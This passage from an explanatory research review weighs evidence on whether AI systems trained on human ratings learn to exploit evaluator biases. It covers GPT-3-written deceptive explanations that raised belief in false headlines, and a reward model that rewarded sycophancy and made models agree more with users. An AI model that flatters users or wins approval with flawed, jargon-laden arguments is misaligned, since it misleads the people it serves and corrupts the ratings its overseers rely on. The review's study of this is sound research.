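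In a study by Danry and colleagues, people who did better on problems with tempting wrong answers were not clearly less affected by deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more after reading a deceptive explanation. They may have accepted bad explanations because they overrated their understanding, but the researchers did not test what participants actually knew.

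GPT-3 wrote these explanations on request, and the researchers selected them by similarity to the headline and other criteria, not by how many people they persuaded. The experiment therefore shows how a false explanation can affect readers, but it provides no evidence that training on approval would produce one.

### Tracing a habit to a human bias

None of these studies has isolated belief fit, repetition or irrelevant science as an effect that an AI system learned to exploit in human evaluators. To do that, a study would have to show that the effect raises people's ratings, that those ratings change what the system writes, and that the change makes people accept more flawed arguments.

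The closest evidence concerns belief fit. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that weights features of an answer separately and gave sycophancy a positive weight. When the researchers penalized sycophancy instead, trained models' feedback on a text depended less on whether the user had claimed to like it. This held for three language models and for kinds of text not included in training. The reward therefore influenced how much the models agreed with users.

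But this reward model had learned from the preferences of an AI judge that followed written guidelines explicitly discouraging sycophancy. The result can't establish whether human belief bias was the source, and it gives a reason to look for other sources. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on ratings from people who believe a claim and another on ratings from people who doubt it, then compare how often each copy defends the claim with a bad argument.

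There is hardly any evidence on repetition. Studies of length don't distinguish answers that restate a claim from answers that add new ones. Votes for answers with varied vocabulary don't settle the question either, since a writer can repeat a claim in different words.

The evidence on technical language is a little better. People slightly preferred AI answers that contained jargon, but the jargon may have carried useful information. Researchers would need to add irrelevant neuroscience or a meaningless equation to otherwise identical answers, check whether evaluators rate the altered answers higher, and see whether a model trained on those ratings starts adding such material.
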